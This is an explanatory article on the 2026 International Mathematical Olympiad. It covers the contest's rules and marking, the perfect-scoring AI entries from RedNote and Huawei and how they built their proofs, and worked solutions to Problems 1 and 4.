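# The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and how AI models solved them

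## The contest, its marking and the rules for AI entries

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. Each country may send a team of up to six, and every contestant works alone on the same six problems. The 67th contest took place in Shanghai in July 2026, with 666 contestants from 117 countries, both records according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Some technology companies also entered AI systems. Two of these systems, Huawei's assistant Celia and the model dots-note-3.0 from the social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese), received full marks, as did seven students.

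Contestants sat Problems 1 to 3 on 15 July and Problems 4 to 6 on 16 July, with four and a half hours each day, from 8:30 am to 1 pm. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the highest possible total is 42. The problems customarily get harder within each day, which makes Problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

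Each participating country except the host may propose up to six problems, which must not have appeared in any competition. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, chooses the final six a few days before the exam. The problems are kept secret for the students' sake, but this also means they cannot be in an AI model's training data, which may cover most of the public internet and include any published problem with its solution.

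The table summarizes the six problems from the text the IMO (2026) published. The official paper has no subject labels, so the labels here are based on each problem's content.

| Problem | Subject | Proposed by | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | Luxembourg | A player keeps replacing pairs of integers on a blackboard, using their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. Prove that exactly one integer above 1 remains, and that its value does not depend on the moves. |
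| 2 | Geometry | Ukraine | Prove a property of the centre of a circle, in a figure made from a triangle, two midpoints and two interior points. |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Russia | Two players in turn mark cuts on a stick, then take turns claiming the pieces. Find the greatest length that the first player can guarantee. |
| 4 | Combinatorics and geometry | Switzerland | One player repeatedly cuts a paper triangle in two, and the other throws away one part each time. Find the angles that the cutter can force to appear. |
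| 5 | Algebra | Latvia | Find every function from the positive real numbers to themselves that satisfies a given two-sided inequality. |
| 6 | Number theory | Taiwan | Each new term of a sequence is the smallest larger integer that meets a common-divisor condition with all earlier terms. Prove that the sequence repeats its pattern. |

Problems 1, 2 and 6 give the statement to prove, so there is no answer to guess. Problems 3, 4 and 5 require finding an answer, but that is only part of the solution.

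### Why a right answer can lose points

A problem easier than any of these shows the difference. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 can one choose so that none divides another? Suppose a contestant answers 50 and argues as follows. The numbers from 51 to 100 work, because twice any of them is more than 100. No smaller number can be added, because doubling it repeatedly eventually gives a number from 51 to 100, which it divides. Therefore 50 is the maximum.

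The answer is correct, and so is everything before the word "therefore". But the contestant has shown only that no number can be added to this particular collection. The argument doesn't rule out a different collection with 51 members. A few more lines would complete the proof. Every whole number is an odd number, called its odd part, times a power of 2 (24, for instance, is 3 × 8). There are only 50 odd numbers below 100, so among any 51 chosen numbers two must have the same odd part, and the smaller of the two divides the larger. Without those lines, the script contains only an example and a correct guess. It would probably earn a point or two, but would get full marks on an exam that checked only final answers.

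Longer proofs offer more places for such a gap. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), lists several that are typical of language models: an unproven assumption, a step that holds in most cases but fails at a boundary, and a citation of a familiar-sounding theorem that does not exist. All of them can appear in fluent prose, so a marker has to check the argument line by line to find them.

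### How the IMO marks a script

The IMO calls its marking process "coordination". The host organisation appoints a team of coordinators for each problem, led by a problem captain, and the Jury approves a marking scheme before the contest. The coordinators and the contestant's team leader read each script separately, then meet to agree on a whole-number mark from 0 to 7. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. The leader, who knows the student's language and handwriting, can point to the line where a badly expressed idea is in fact complete.

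Writing the scheme is hard because the coordinators have to do it before they see any student's work. An unusual proof, whether by a student or a machine, therefore needs more judgement from the markers than one close to the official solution. One coordinator, who blogs as vEnhance, writes that everyone on the team first had to try the problem, and then they discussed possible solutions. The first draft of the scheme took nearly a whole day.

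Medals depend on each contestant's total score. The regulations limit them to half of the contestants, unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, and require gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. In 2026 the boundaries were 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, counts 55 gold medals, 105 silver and 189 bronze. The total of 349 is 16 more than half the number of contestants, so two thirds of the Jury must have voted to exceed the limit.

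A total of 29 is equivalent to four complete solutions plus one point. One member of the British team won gold this way, with no points on Problem 3 and one on Problem 6. The gold boundary changes from year to year. According to the IMO's *Results*, it was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the equivalent of five complete solutions. Because the standard for "gold-medal level", a phrase AI companies like to use, varies with the boundary, points are a better guide to performance.

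### AI results in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal total one point short of gold. They did not work under exam conditions, since people first translated the problems into a formal mathematical language and the systems then needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) called these the first AI scores to reach the gold boundary. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both solved Problems 1 to 5 but not Problem 6, for which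 only six of that year's 630 contestants received full marks.

The IMO certified only one of these results, Google DeepMind's 35 points from 2025. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score and adding that the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the company as part of the "inaugural cohort" to receive official grading, so the silver-level result of 2024 was not officially graded. OpenAI was not an official entrant. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI declined, and Brown said nobody offered it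 an ordinary-language option.

Even the certified result had weaker backing than a student's score. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that there were no formal agreements or regulations for AI participation that year, and that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Marking of that kind lacks the leader's input and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent across scripts. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that, according to Dolinar, the IMO could judge only the proofs and could not validate the companies' methods, the amount of computing they used or the absence of human help.

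### The conditions in 2026

The procedure in 2026 seems to have been more orderly, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the companies. Neither the IMO's general regulations nor its annual regulations for Shanghai have a rule on AI entries, and the closing notice from the IMO (2026) does not mention them. The organisers have put in writing only the rules for the students, including the exam times, the scale from 0 to 7 and the approved marking schemes.

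*小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 网易 that is mainly about RedNote's result, gives the fullest description of the AI procedure. Each company received the day's three problems after the students finished that day's exam and had to return its proofs as PDFs by a deadline. The model read the English text itself, and staff could only keep the system running. IMO markers from several countries then graded the proofs by the official standard. The news agency AFP reports the same order of events and quotes RedNote as saying that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited".

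A second company, the chip maker NVIDIA, gives an independent account of some of this. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes its entry in detail, a system based on its Nemotron models. The system received the organisers' own problem statements in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for formulas. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems, the same as the students, and official IMO graders marked all six of its proofs. RedNote's model also worked from the original LaTeX, according to 机器之心.

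Two entrants with no obvious reason to coordinate their accounts agree on the form of the problems, the existence of a deadline and who did the marking, so these points look fairly reliable. Only NVIDIA's report gives the exact length of the deadline, though the organisers probably set the same one for every company. The ban on human help is the least certain point. RedNote states it as a rule and NVIDIA describes an automatic process consistent with it, but the organisers have published nothing on how they checked compliance, or whether they could. The problem Dolinar described in 2025 remains, because markers can judge whether a proof is correct but can't tell from the page who or what had the idea. Timing made compliance slightly harder to check, since hundreds of students had already left the exam hall knowing the problems by the time the companies received each paper.

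The AI entries also worked under different conditions from the students in some respects. RedNote's model could write and run Python programs while it worked, though students were not allowed to use laptops. NVIDIA's model had no external tools or internet access. Neither company mentions a limit on computing power, and without one the deadline restricts a machine much less than a person. NVIDIA's system produced hundreds of attempts at each problem in parallel, and the whole competition run took about 4,800 hours of processor time. As far as the published accounts show, no team leader spoke for the AI entries, so markers may have read an obscure passage in an AI proof less sympathetically than the same passage from a student.

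Huawei, RedNote and NVIDIA are the publicly known official entrants. Huawei's and RedNote's systems got perfect scores. NVIDIA's scored 30, one point above the gold boundary. It got full marks on every problem except 3 and 6, which earned it a single point each. The organisers have not published a list of entrants, so other companies may have entered, done worse and not announced their results. The known scores therefore don't show how often an AI system of this generation would succeed.

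## How dots-note-3.0 and Celia produced their proofs

RedNote and Huawei have disclosed much less about their entries than NVIDIA has about its own. RedNote has described its system's general design and published at least one of its proofs. Huawei has released little beyond its score and a list of abilities. Neither company has published a log of its run, so almost everything known about the two systems comes from the companies or from journalists repeating their claims.

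### The loop that RedNote describes

Dots studio, the RedNote laboratory that made dots-note-3.0, gave the most precise account. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) states that the laboratory built an internal harness around a branch of the model dots3-note Preview. A harness is the program around a model that controls when it runs, what text it receives, which tools it may use and which output counts as the result. RedNote's harness generated proofs recursively, with each round's output becoming material for the next, and used tools to evaluate and improve the proofs.

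According to 机器之心, the rounds have three stages, called Proof, Verify and Refine. In the Proof stage, the model tries different approaches and writes several candidate solutions. In the Verify stage, it checks whether each argument is correct and complete, looks for missing conditions and skipped steps, and suggests repairs. In the Refine stage, it rewrites weak passages and combines material from several rounds into one proof, which can then go through Verify and Refine again. The dots team calls this "recursive self-critique" (递归自我批判).

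The earlier example, choosing numbers from 1 to 100 so that none divides another, shows how a round can improve a proof. Suppose the first draft is the flawed argument, which shows only that nothing can be added to the collection from 51 to 100. A good Verify stage would identify the gap, which is that a different collection might be larger. Refine can then fill it with the argument about odd parts. A second check would cover the new lines, including the claim that there are exactly 50 odd numbers below 100.

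If Verify accepts a faulty first draft, the loop ends and the script loses most of its marks. The system therefore depends on accurate checking, which is hard for a model that has just made the mistake, because whatever made a false step look plausible in the draft can do so again on review. RedNote has not said how often Verify passed a faulty proof or rejected a sound one. It also hasn't said whether one model did all three jobs or whether it trained a separate verifier.

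Press accounts differ slightly on the tools the model used. 网易 writes in one place that the model worked only in natural language, from reading the problem to writing the proof, and in another that it combined natural language with running Python code. 机器之心 also mentions Python as an aid to the analysis. These descriptions could both be accurate if the model wrote its arguments in ordinary prose and used code for side calculations. dots studio also mentions tools in its own statement, so the reports of a loop that mixed prose with Python seem sound.

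No account gives an example of the code, but a program could help guess an answer or find a counterexample to a false step. In the number example, a short script can check all the collections of numbers from 1 to 20, about a million of them, and find that the largest valid one has 10 members. That suggests that the answer is always half. The same search is infeasible for the numbers up to 100, which have more than 10³⁰ collections. The pattern also doesn't prove the general case, which needs a separate argument.

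RedNote's system did not use Lean or any other formal proof language, according to 机器之心. A language model therefore checked the proofs in the Verify stage, and the IMO's markers were the first to check them from outside the system.

The six proofs each earned 7 points, but RedNote has not published the number of candidates per problem, the number of rounds, the time each problem took or the total computing used. These figures matter for judging the result, because a system that finds a proof in ten drafts is much better at mathematics than one that needs ten thousand. For comparison, Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system had produced all six of its submitted proofs by the time it had generated about 707 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

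### The model inside the harness

Dots3-note Preview is a mixture-of-experts model. A language model is a stack of layers that process text token by token. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, which are called parameters or weights. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses nearly all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The router and the experts develop a division of labour during training, without anyone assigning subjects, and it often doesn't match human subjects such as geometry or algebra.

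On the model's public page, dots studio lists 280 billion total parameters, with 16 billion active for each token. The model has one dense layer and 45 layers with experts. Each of those 45 layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token.

The published dimensions make it possible to check roughly where the 280 billion parameters are. If each expert consists of the usual three tables of 5,120 by 1,536 numbers, it has about 24 million parameters. Then

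- all the experts together have 24 million × 257 × 45, or about 273 billion parameters, which is nearly the whole model;
- the experts that one token uses have 24 million × 9 × 45, or about 9.6 billion.

The remaining active parameters, about 6 billion, are in the parts of the model that process every token, such as the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones.

This design reduces the computation for each token to roughly that of a 16-billion-parameter model, although the hardware must still hold all 280 billion parameters in memory. Dots studio recommends a single server with eight graphics processors for a compressed version. RedNote's first open model, dots.llm1, had 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, according to The Decoder's *Rednote releases its first open-source LLM with a Mixture-of-Experts architecture*. The total has since nearly doubled, while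 the number of active parameters has grown by only about a seventh.

Low cost per token suits a harness that writes, checks and rewrites many drafts. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, also explains that "note" is the lightest of three versions of the model, and the larger two are called "jazz" and "aria". So RedNote apparently did not need its biggest model for a perfect score. The run may still have been expensive, because a small model that produces an enormous amount of text can cost more than a large one that produces little, and RedNote has not said how much text its model produced.

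One part of the published training method, a technique called TEMPO, may be relevant to the self-checking. According to Van Weelie, dots studio developed it for tasks that can take more than ten hours for an AI agent, which is a model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A single reward at the end of such a task gives little indication of which steps helped, so TEMPO divides the task into stretches of several steps. After each stretch, the same model that is doing the task estimates how well the rest is likely to go, and training can use that estimate immediately.

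This training gives a model practice in assessing its own unfinished work, which is close to what the Verify stage requires. The connection is a guess, because dots studio has not said that it trained the IMO branch this way. The evidence for TEMPO is also limited. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, dots studio reports scores 31.5 percent above those of the starting model and 20.6 percent above those from GRPO, a common training method. Van Weelie points out that these numbers appear only in a chart caption, without the number of runs or the variation between them.

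### Why the released weights are not the system that scored 42

In July RedNote promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", as Chen reported. On 14 August it released dots3-note Preview as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Its Apache 2.0 licence also allows commercial use. Many readers took this for the IMO winner. The text of 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) more carefully describes the release as a version from the same series as the winning model.

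Dots studio attributes the score to a branch of dots3-note Preview. A branch is a copy that developers work on separately, usually by training it further, so its weights probably differ from Preview's. The laboratory has not explained what it changed. It may have trained the branch on thousands of proofs, or hardly altered it.

RedNote did not release the harness either. Van Weelie notes that the result belongs to "a branch of the model inside a bespoke harness" and that coverage giving the released model a score of 42 overstates what RedNote released. Someone who downloads the weights and asks once for a proof of Problem 3 gets something like a first draft from a model closely related to the one used in the competition. A capable programmer could write a new Proof, Verify and Refine loop around it, since the idea is simple, but would have to guess the instructions for each stage, the number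 of drafts and the rule for choosing the final one. A different score would therefore be weak evidence about RedNote's own system.

Dots studio promised to publish a technical report within a week of the release. The report was to cover architecture, training and evaluation, and might have filled some of these gaps. It had not appeared when van Weelie checked on 17 August, though it was not yet late. The model's page says "Full Report (coming soon)", and the studio does not seem to have published the report since. Even a complete report on dots3-note Preview might not cover the competition system, as the model's page does not mention the IMO.

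### What Huawei has disclosed about Celia

*Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), the version of Huawei's announcement on the Chinese portal 中华网, dated 21 July, reports that a "Xiaoyi AI competition agent" took part at the IMO's special invitation and won gold with full marks after two days of problems. Xiaoyi is Celia's Chinese name. The short announcement mentions progress in modelling complex problems, long-range reasoning, the coordinated use of tools and strict verification, but doesn't explain how any of them works.

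In a longer trade press article, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, 钟 (2026) stresses that the entrant was an agent optimised for competitions, not a general-purpose model. The assistant that Huawei's customers use should therefore not be credited with the 42 points. 钟 divides the competition system into three parts.

Problem modelling turns a problem in ordinary language into a formal representation. The number example could become a set S of integers from 1 to 100, the condition that a does not divide b for any two different members a and b, and the goal of making S as large as possible. This removes ambiguity and gives software a form it can process. 钟 does not name the formal language. If it was a language like Lean, a computer could have checked whole proofs before Huawei submitted them, and Celia would have worked very differently from RedNote's system. The two systems may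 have been much alike if the representation was only a list of variables and conditions.

The second part, a long-range reasoning engine, carries out arguments of many steps and goes back to verify intermediate results. On this description, Celia checks parts of an argument while building it, whereas RedNote's Verify stage checks existing drafts. Both approaches could catch some of the same mistakes. Checking early reduces the work wasted on a proof that goes wrong near the start, but some errors, such as a missed case, show up only in the complete proof.

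The third part of Celia is its tools, which include symbolic computation and geometric drawing. Symbolic computation, which is exact algebra done by computer, could help with a problem like the second one in Shanghai, because a geometric figure becomes a system of equations once its points have coordinates. If three points seem to lie on a line, an accurate drawing can show that they don't before Celia tries to prove that they do.

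This outline is consistent with Huawei's announcement but goes well beyond it, and 钟 gives no source for the technical details, so it is hard to say how far to trust it. It is also general enough to fit many mathematical agents of 2026. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, a syndicated news report, adds only Huawei's remark that Celia had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" in several fields of mathematics. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* names the underlying model as openPangu 2.0 Pro, an open-source model optimised for Huawei's own Ascend chips, but gives no source. Huawei's announcement mentions neither the model nor the chips. It also omits how many attempts Celia made and how it chose among them. Less is known about Celia's method than about RedNote's, in which the three stages at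 least have names and functions.

### The public proofs and the official scores

RedNote's proof of Problem 3, one of the two hardest problems, is public. 机器之心 links to it as a PDF on dots studio's site, in a folder for 2026 IMO proofs, so the laboratory may well have posted the other five proofs there too. Huawei does not appear to have published any of Celia's proofs, so mathematicians have to rely entirely on the markers' assessment of them.

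Huawei's announcement quotes, in English, a statement from Dolinar, the IMO's president: "The solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". Dolinar gave Google DeepMind (2025) a similar confirmation of its 35 points the year before, which that company also published itself. The sentence about Huawei gives the score but does not name Celia or describe how the solutions were produced, so it is no evidence for Huawei's account of its technology.

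The main evidence for RedNote's score is the company's own statement, repeated by news organisations, that it received an officially certified 42. There is little reason to doubt this, since the company made the claim within days of a contest in its home city and the IMO could easily have contradicted it. The markers also did not give every AI entry full marks. NVIDIA's received only one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Both perfect scores look reliable as judgements of the written proofs.

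### Which company was first

Sources disagree about whether Huawei or RedNote was the first to reach a perfect score. Huawei's announcement appeared on 中华网 at 10:33 pm on 21 July, with a headline about the world's first agent to solve the IMO problems with full marks. At 10:06 the next morning, 网易 carried an article that credited RedNote instead. It also called dots-note-3.0 the second model, after Google's Gemini, to receive official gold-level certification, a count that omits Huawei. That afternoon 钟 wrote that Huawei had been first, and in the evening Chen wrote the same of RedNote. 机器之心 and 字母榜 were still crediting RedNote in August.

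The disagreement is partly about terminology. Huawei's claim is about an "agent", while RedNote said, as quoted by NDTV, that no "large language model" had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging. RedNote's statement is true of every earlier IMO, and it does not strictly imply that RedNote finished ahead of Huawei. The distinction between an agent and a large language model is weak here, because RedNote's model also worked in steps with tools, which makes it an agent by the usual definition.

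Among the dated reports of a perfect score, Huawei's is the earliest by about eleven and a half hours. Nobody has published when either system finished its proofs or when the markers agreed on the scores, so the dates show only who announced first. Because both systems worked on the same problems, the fairest description is that the two companies share the achievement.

They share it only among officially marked entries. NDTV also reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other systems, including one from the startup Axiom Math, and counted 42 points for each, though none of these entries was officially marked.

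## Problems 1 and 4: a blackboard of integers and a triangle-cutting game

Each day of the contest opened with a game. In Problem 1, a single player chooses freely at every turn, and the contestant must prove that the choices don't affect the final result. In Problem 4, two players compete, and the contestant must determine when one of them can force a win. Both games can go in too many ways to check one by one, so a proof needs an invariant, which is a quantity or property that no permitted move can change.

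A simpler game shows how an invariant works. A player starts with the numbers 1 to 10 and repeatedly replaces two numbers on the board with their sum. The total starts at 55 and no move changes it, so the last number left is 55, whatever order the player chose. In Problem 1 the total and the product both change, so the difficulty is to find a quantity that doesn't.

### Problem 1: the rules and some definitions

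A blackboard has 2026 integers on it, all greater than 1 and not necessarily different. The player, Confucius, picks two integers m and n from different places on the board, both greater than 1, and replaces them with

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) ÷ gcd(m, n).

He continues as long as such a move exists. Part (a) is to prove that after finitely many moves, exactly one integer M on the board is greater than 1, and part (b) is to prove that the value of M does not depend on his choices.

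The greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), is the largest integer that divides both m and n. The least common multiple, lcm(m, n), is the smallest positive integer divisible by both. For 8 and 12, the gcd is 4 and the lcm is 24, so a move on these two numbers produces 4 and 6.

The gcd and lcm are easier to handle through prime factors. Every integer above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order, and the exponent of a prime is the number of times it occurs in that product. Since 24 = 2³ × 3, the exponent of 2 in 24 is 3, the exponent of 3 is 1 and the exponent of 5 is 0. For each prime, the gcd of two numbers has the smaller of their two exponents and the lcm has the larger. For 8 = 2³ and 12 = 2² × 3, the gcd is 2² = 4 and the lcm is 2³ × 3 = 24. Also, gcd(m, n) × lcm(m, n) = m × n, because for each prime the smaller and larger exponents have the same sum as the original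 two.

### Why exactly one number above 1 remains

The two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which equals m × n ÷ gcd(m, n). A move therefore reduces the product of all the numbers on the board if m and n have a common factor greater than 1, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

- If gcd(m, n) = 1, Confucius writes 1 and m × n. The product of all the numbers on the board stays the same, and the board gains a 1.
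- If gcd(m, n) is greater than 1, the move divides the product of the board by gcd(m, n), so the product falls to half or less.

Every move either lowers the product or adds a new 1. The product is a positive integer and never rises, so it can fall only finitely many times. Confucius may pick only numbers above 1, so every 1 stays on the board, and since the board has only 2026 places, he can add a new 1 only finitely many times. The game must therefore end, and it can end only when fewer than two numbers above 1 remain.

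This still allows a board with nothing but 1s. To rule that out, suppose a move turned both chosen numbers, m and n, into 1. Then gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) ÷ gcd(m, n) would both be 1, so the lcm would be 1. But m is greater than 1 and divides the lcm, so this is impossible. Every move therefore leaves at least one number above 1, and the final board has exactly one.

Evan Chen (2026) gives the two cases above in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, dated the day after the second exam, and adds only that they imply the result. The notes are deliberately terse, and an experienced reader can supply the missing step. A contestant would be wiser to write it out, because the problem asks for exactly one number, not at most one.

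A single counter can replace the two cases. It is the total number of prime factors of the numbers on the board, counted with repetition, plus the number of entries greater than 1. When m and n have no common factor, the total number of prime factors stays the same, but the board has one fewer entry above 1. When they do have a common factor, the total falls by the number of prime factors of gcd(m, n), and the number of entries above 1 cannot rise. The counter therefore falls at every move, and since it is never negative, the moves must end. Unlike the product, it also gives a fairly tight limit on the number of moves.

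### The invariant in the exponents

For part (b), take one prime p and look only at its exponents. Suppose they are x in one of the chosen numbers and y in the other, with x no larger than y. The gcd has exponent x and the lcm has exponent y. Dividing the lcm by the gcd subtracts the exponents, so the move replaces

x and y with x and y − x.

This leaves the greatest common divisor of the two exponents unchanged. Any integer that divides both x and y also divides y − x, and any integer that divides both x and y − x also divides their sum, y, so the old and new pairs have the same common divisors. The move does not change the other 2024 numbers, so the gcd of all 2026 exponents of p stays the same throughout the game.

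Some of the exponents may be 0. Every integer divides 0, so a 0 doesn't change the gcd of a list that contains a nonzero number. If all the exponents are 0, their gcd is 0 by convention.

At the end, the board has 2025 copies of 1, in which p has exponent 0, and the number M. The gcd of these exponents is the exponent of p in M. The gcd has not changed since the start, so this exponent equals the gcd of the exponents of p in the original 2026 numbers, which Confucius cannot influence. The same argument applies to every prime, and the exponents of all the primes determine M, which proves part (b).

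The invariant gives a second reason why the board cannot end as all 1s. Some prime divides one of the original numbers, so the gcd of that prime's exponents is positive at the start, but it would be 0 on a board of 1s.

Evan Chen describes the process as essentially a Euclidean algorithm with 2026 numbers. Euclid's method finds the gcd of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, and each move on the blackboard does one such subtraction on the exponents of every prime at once. The number with the smaller exponent of 2 may have the larger exponent of 3, so a single move can subtract in different directions for different primes. This makes the numbers on the board look erratic, but the proof still works because it treats each prime separately.

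### The board 8, 32, 27

The proof works for any number of starting integers, so an example can use just three, such as 8, 32 and 27. Since 8 = 2³, 32 = 2⁵ and 27 = 3³, the exponents of 2 are 3, 5 and 0, with gcd 1. The exponents of 3 are 0, 0 and 3, with gcd 3. The final number must therefore be 2¹ × 3³ = 54.

The table shows two games on this board. In Game A, Confucius begins with 8 and 32. In Game B, he begins with 8 and 27, which have no common factor greater than 1.

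| Moves made | Board in Game A | Exponents of 2 | Board in Game B | Exponents of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 32, 27 | 3, 5, 0 | 8, 32, 27 | 3, 5, 0 |
| 1 | 8, 4, 27 | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 32, 216 | 0, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 27 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 8, 108 | 0, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 27 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 54 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 27 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 54 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 54 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 27 | 0, 1, 0 |
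| 6 | finished | | 1, 1, 54 | 0, 0, 1 |

The gcd of the exponents of 2 is 1 in every row of both games. The table omits the exponents of 3 because they never change, with 3³ always in the third place. Game B takes one more move than Game A. It reaches 54 after three moves, then goes down to 27 and back up to 54.

The counter starts at 14 on this board, which has 11 prime factors and three entries above 1. It ends at 5, because the only entry above 1 is then 54, which has four prime factors. So no game on this board can last more than nine moves.

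### Problem 4: the rules and the answer

Shan-Yu and Mulan both know an angle θ between 0° and 180°. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle of any shape and size. If the triangle has an angle of exactly θ, Mulan wins. Otherwise, she chooses a point on one of the sides, not at a corner, and cuts straight from there to the opposite corner. Shan-Yu throws away one of the two resulting triangles, and the game continues with the other. The task is to find all values of θ for which Mulan can guarantee a win in finitely many steps, however Shan-Yu plays.

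The answer is θ = 180°/n for every integer n ≥ 2, which gives 90°, 60°, 45°, 36°, 30° and so on. Mulan can force some angles that aren't a whole number of degrees, such as 180°/7 (about 25.7°), but she can't force 50° or 120°. A complete solution needs a winning strategy for Mulan at every angle on the list and a defence for Shan-Yu at every other angle.

If Mulan cuts triangle ABC from A to a point D on side BC, one piece, ABD, keeps the angle at B, and the other, ACD, keeps the angle at C. The cut divides the angle at A between them. The outcome of the game depends on the two new angles at D, one in each piece, which add up to 180° because BC is a straight line.

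### Mulan's strategy

Mulan can win from any triangle with an angle that is a whole multiple of θ. Suppose the angle is kθ, where k is an integer of at least 2. She cuts it into θ and (k − 1)θ. If Shan-Yu keeps the piece with θ, Mulan wins. If he keeps the other piece, the remaining triangle has an angle of (k − 1)θ, and she repeats the process. After at most k − 1 cuts, the remaining triangle has an angle of θ.

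She therefore wants a cut that gives both pieces an angle that is a multiple of θ. In Evan Chen's solution, she first makes a right triangle by cutting from the largest angle perpendicular to the opposite side. The other two angles are both less than 90°, so the cut meets that side between its ends, and both pieces have a 90° angle. If θ is 90°, this cut ends the game.

Now let n be at least 3. Call the right triangle ABC, with the 90° angle at A and the smaller of the other two angles at B. The angles at B and C add up to 90°, so the one at B is at most 45°. Mulan looks for a multiple kθ that is greater than 45° and at most 90°. If θ is 45° or less, consecutive multiples are at most 45° apart, so one of them falls in this range. The only larger value still to consider is θ = 60°, which is already in the range.

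She then cuts from A so that the part of the angle at A next to B is kθ minus the angle at B. This is a positive angle smaller than 90°, so the cut is possible. An exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so

angle ADC = angle B + (kθ − angle B) = kθ.

The other angle at D is 180° − kθ. Since 180° = nθ, that angle is (n − k)θ, which is also a multiple of θ. So Mulan has the multiple she needs whichever piece Shan-Yu keeps.

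Take θ = 60° and a triangle with angles of 90°, 50° and 40°. The right angle is at A and the 40° is at B. The multiple in the range is 60° itself, so Mulan cuts off 60° − 40° = 20° of the right angle, on the side next to B. The pieces have these angles:

- ACD has 50°, 70° and 60°, so Mulan wins if Shan-Yu keeps it.
- ABD has 40°, 20° and 120°, and 120° is twice θ.

If Shan-Yu keeps ABD, she cuts the 120° angle into two 60° angles. One new piece has angles of 20°, 60° and 100°, and the other has 40°, 60° and 80°. Both contain a 60° angle, so she wins after two cuts whichever one he keeps.

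The right triangle is convenient but not necessary. In any triangle, let A be the corner with the largest angle. As D moves along the side from B to C, the angle ADC grows from the angle at B to the sum of the angles at A and B, a range as wide as the angle at A. The largest angle of a triangle is at least 60°, and θ is at most 60° when n is at least 3, so unless the triangle already has an angle of θ, the range is wider than θ and contains a multiple of θ. Mulan can choose D so that her first cut makes angle ADC equal to that multiple, and the angle on the other side of D is then a multiple of θ too. With this strategy, she wins in at most n − 1 cuts.

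### Shan-Yu's defence

Now suppose that θ is not 180°/n for any integer n, that is, 180° is not a whole multiple of θ. Call a triangle safe if none of its angles is a multiple of θ. A safe triangle has no angle equal to θ, so Mulan has not won while the triangle is safe. Shan-Yu needs a safe triangle to start with and a way to keep a safe piece after every cut.

An equilateral triangle is always a safe start, because if its 60° angles were multiples of θ, then 180° = 3 × 60° would be too.

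The rest of the defence relies on the fact that if one angle is a multiple of θ and another is not, then neither their sum nor their difference is a multiple of θ. If either were, the second angle would be too, because adding or subtracting multiples of θ gives another multiple of θ.

Suppose ABC is safe, but Mulan's cut from A to D makes the piece ABD unsafe. The angle at B is also an angle of ABC, so one of the other two angles of ABD must be a multiple of θ.

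If angle BAD is a multiple, then angle DAC equals angle BAC minus a multiple, so it is not a multiple. Angle ADC equals the angle at B plus angle BAD, so it is not a multiple either.

If angle ADB is a multiple, then angle ADC is not, because the two add up to 180°, which is not a multiple. The remaining angle, DAC, equals angle ADB minus the angle at C, by the exterior angle rule again, so it is not a multiple either.

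The piece ACD also has the old angle at C, which was safe from the start. So ACD is safe in both cases, and Shan-Yu keeps it. Mulan can never make both pieces unsafe, so Shan-Yu can go on forever.

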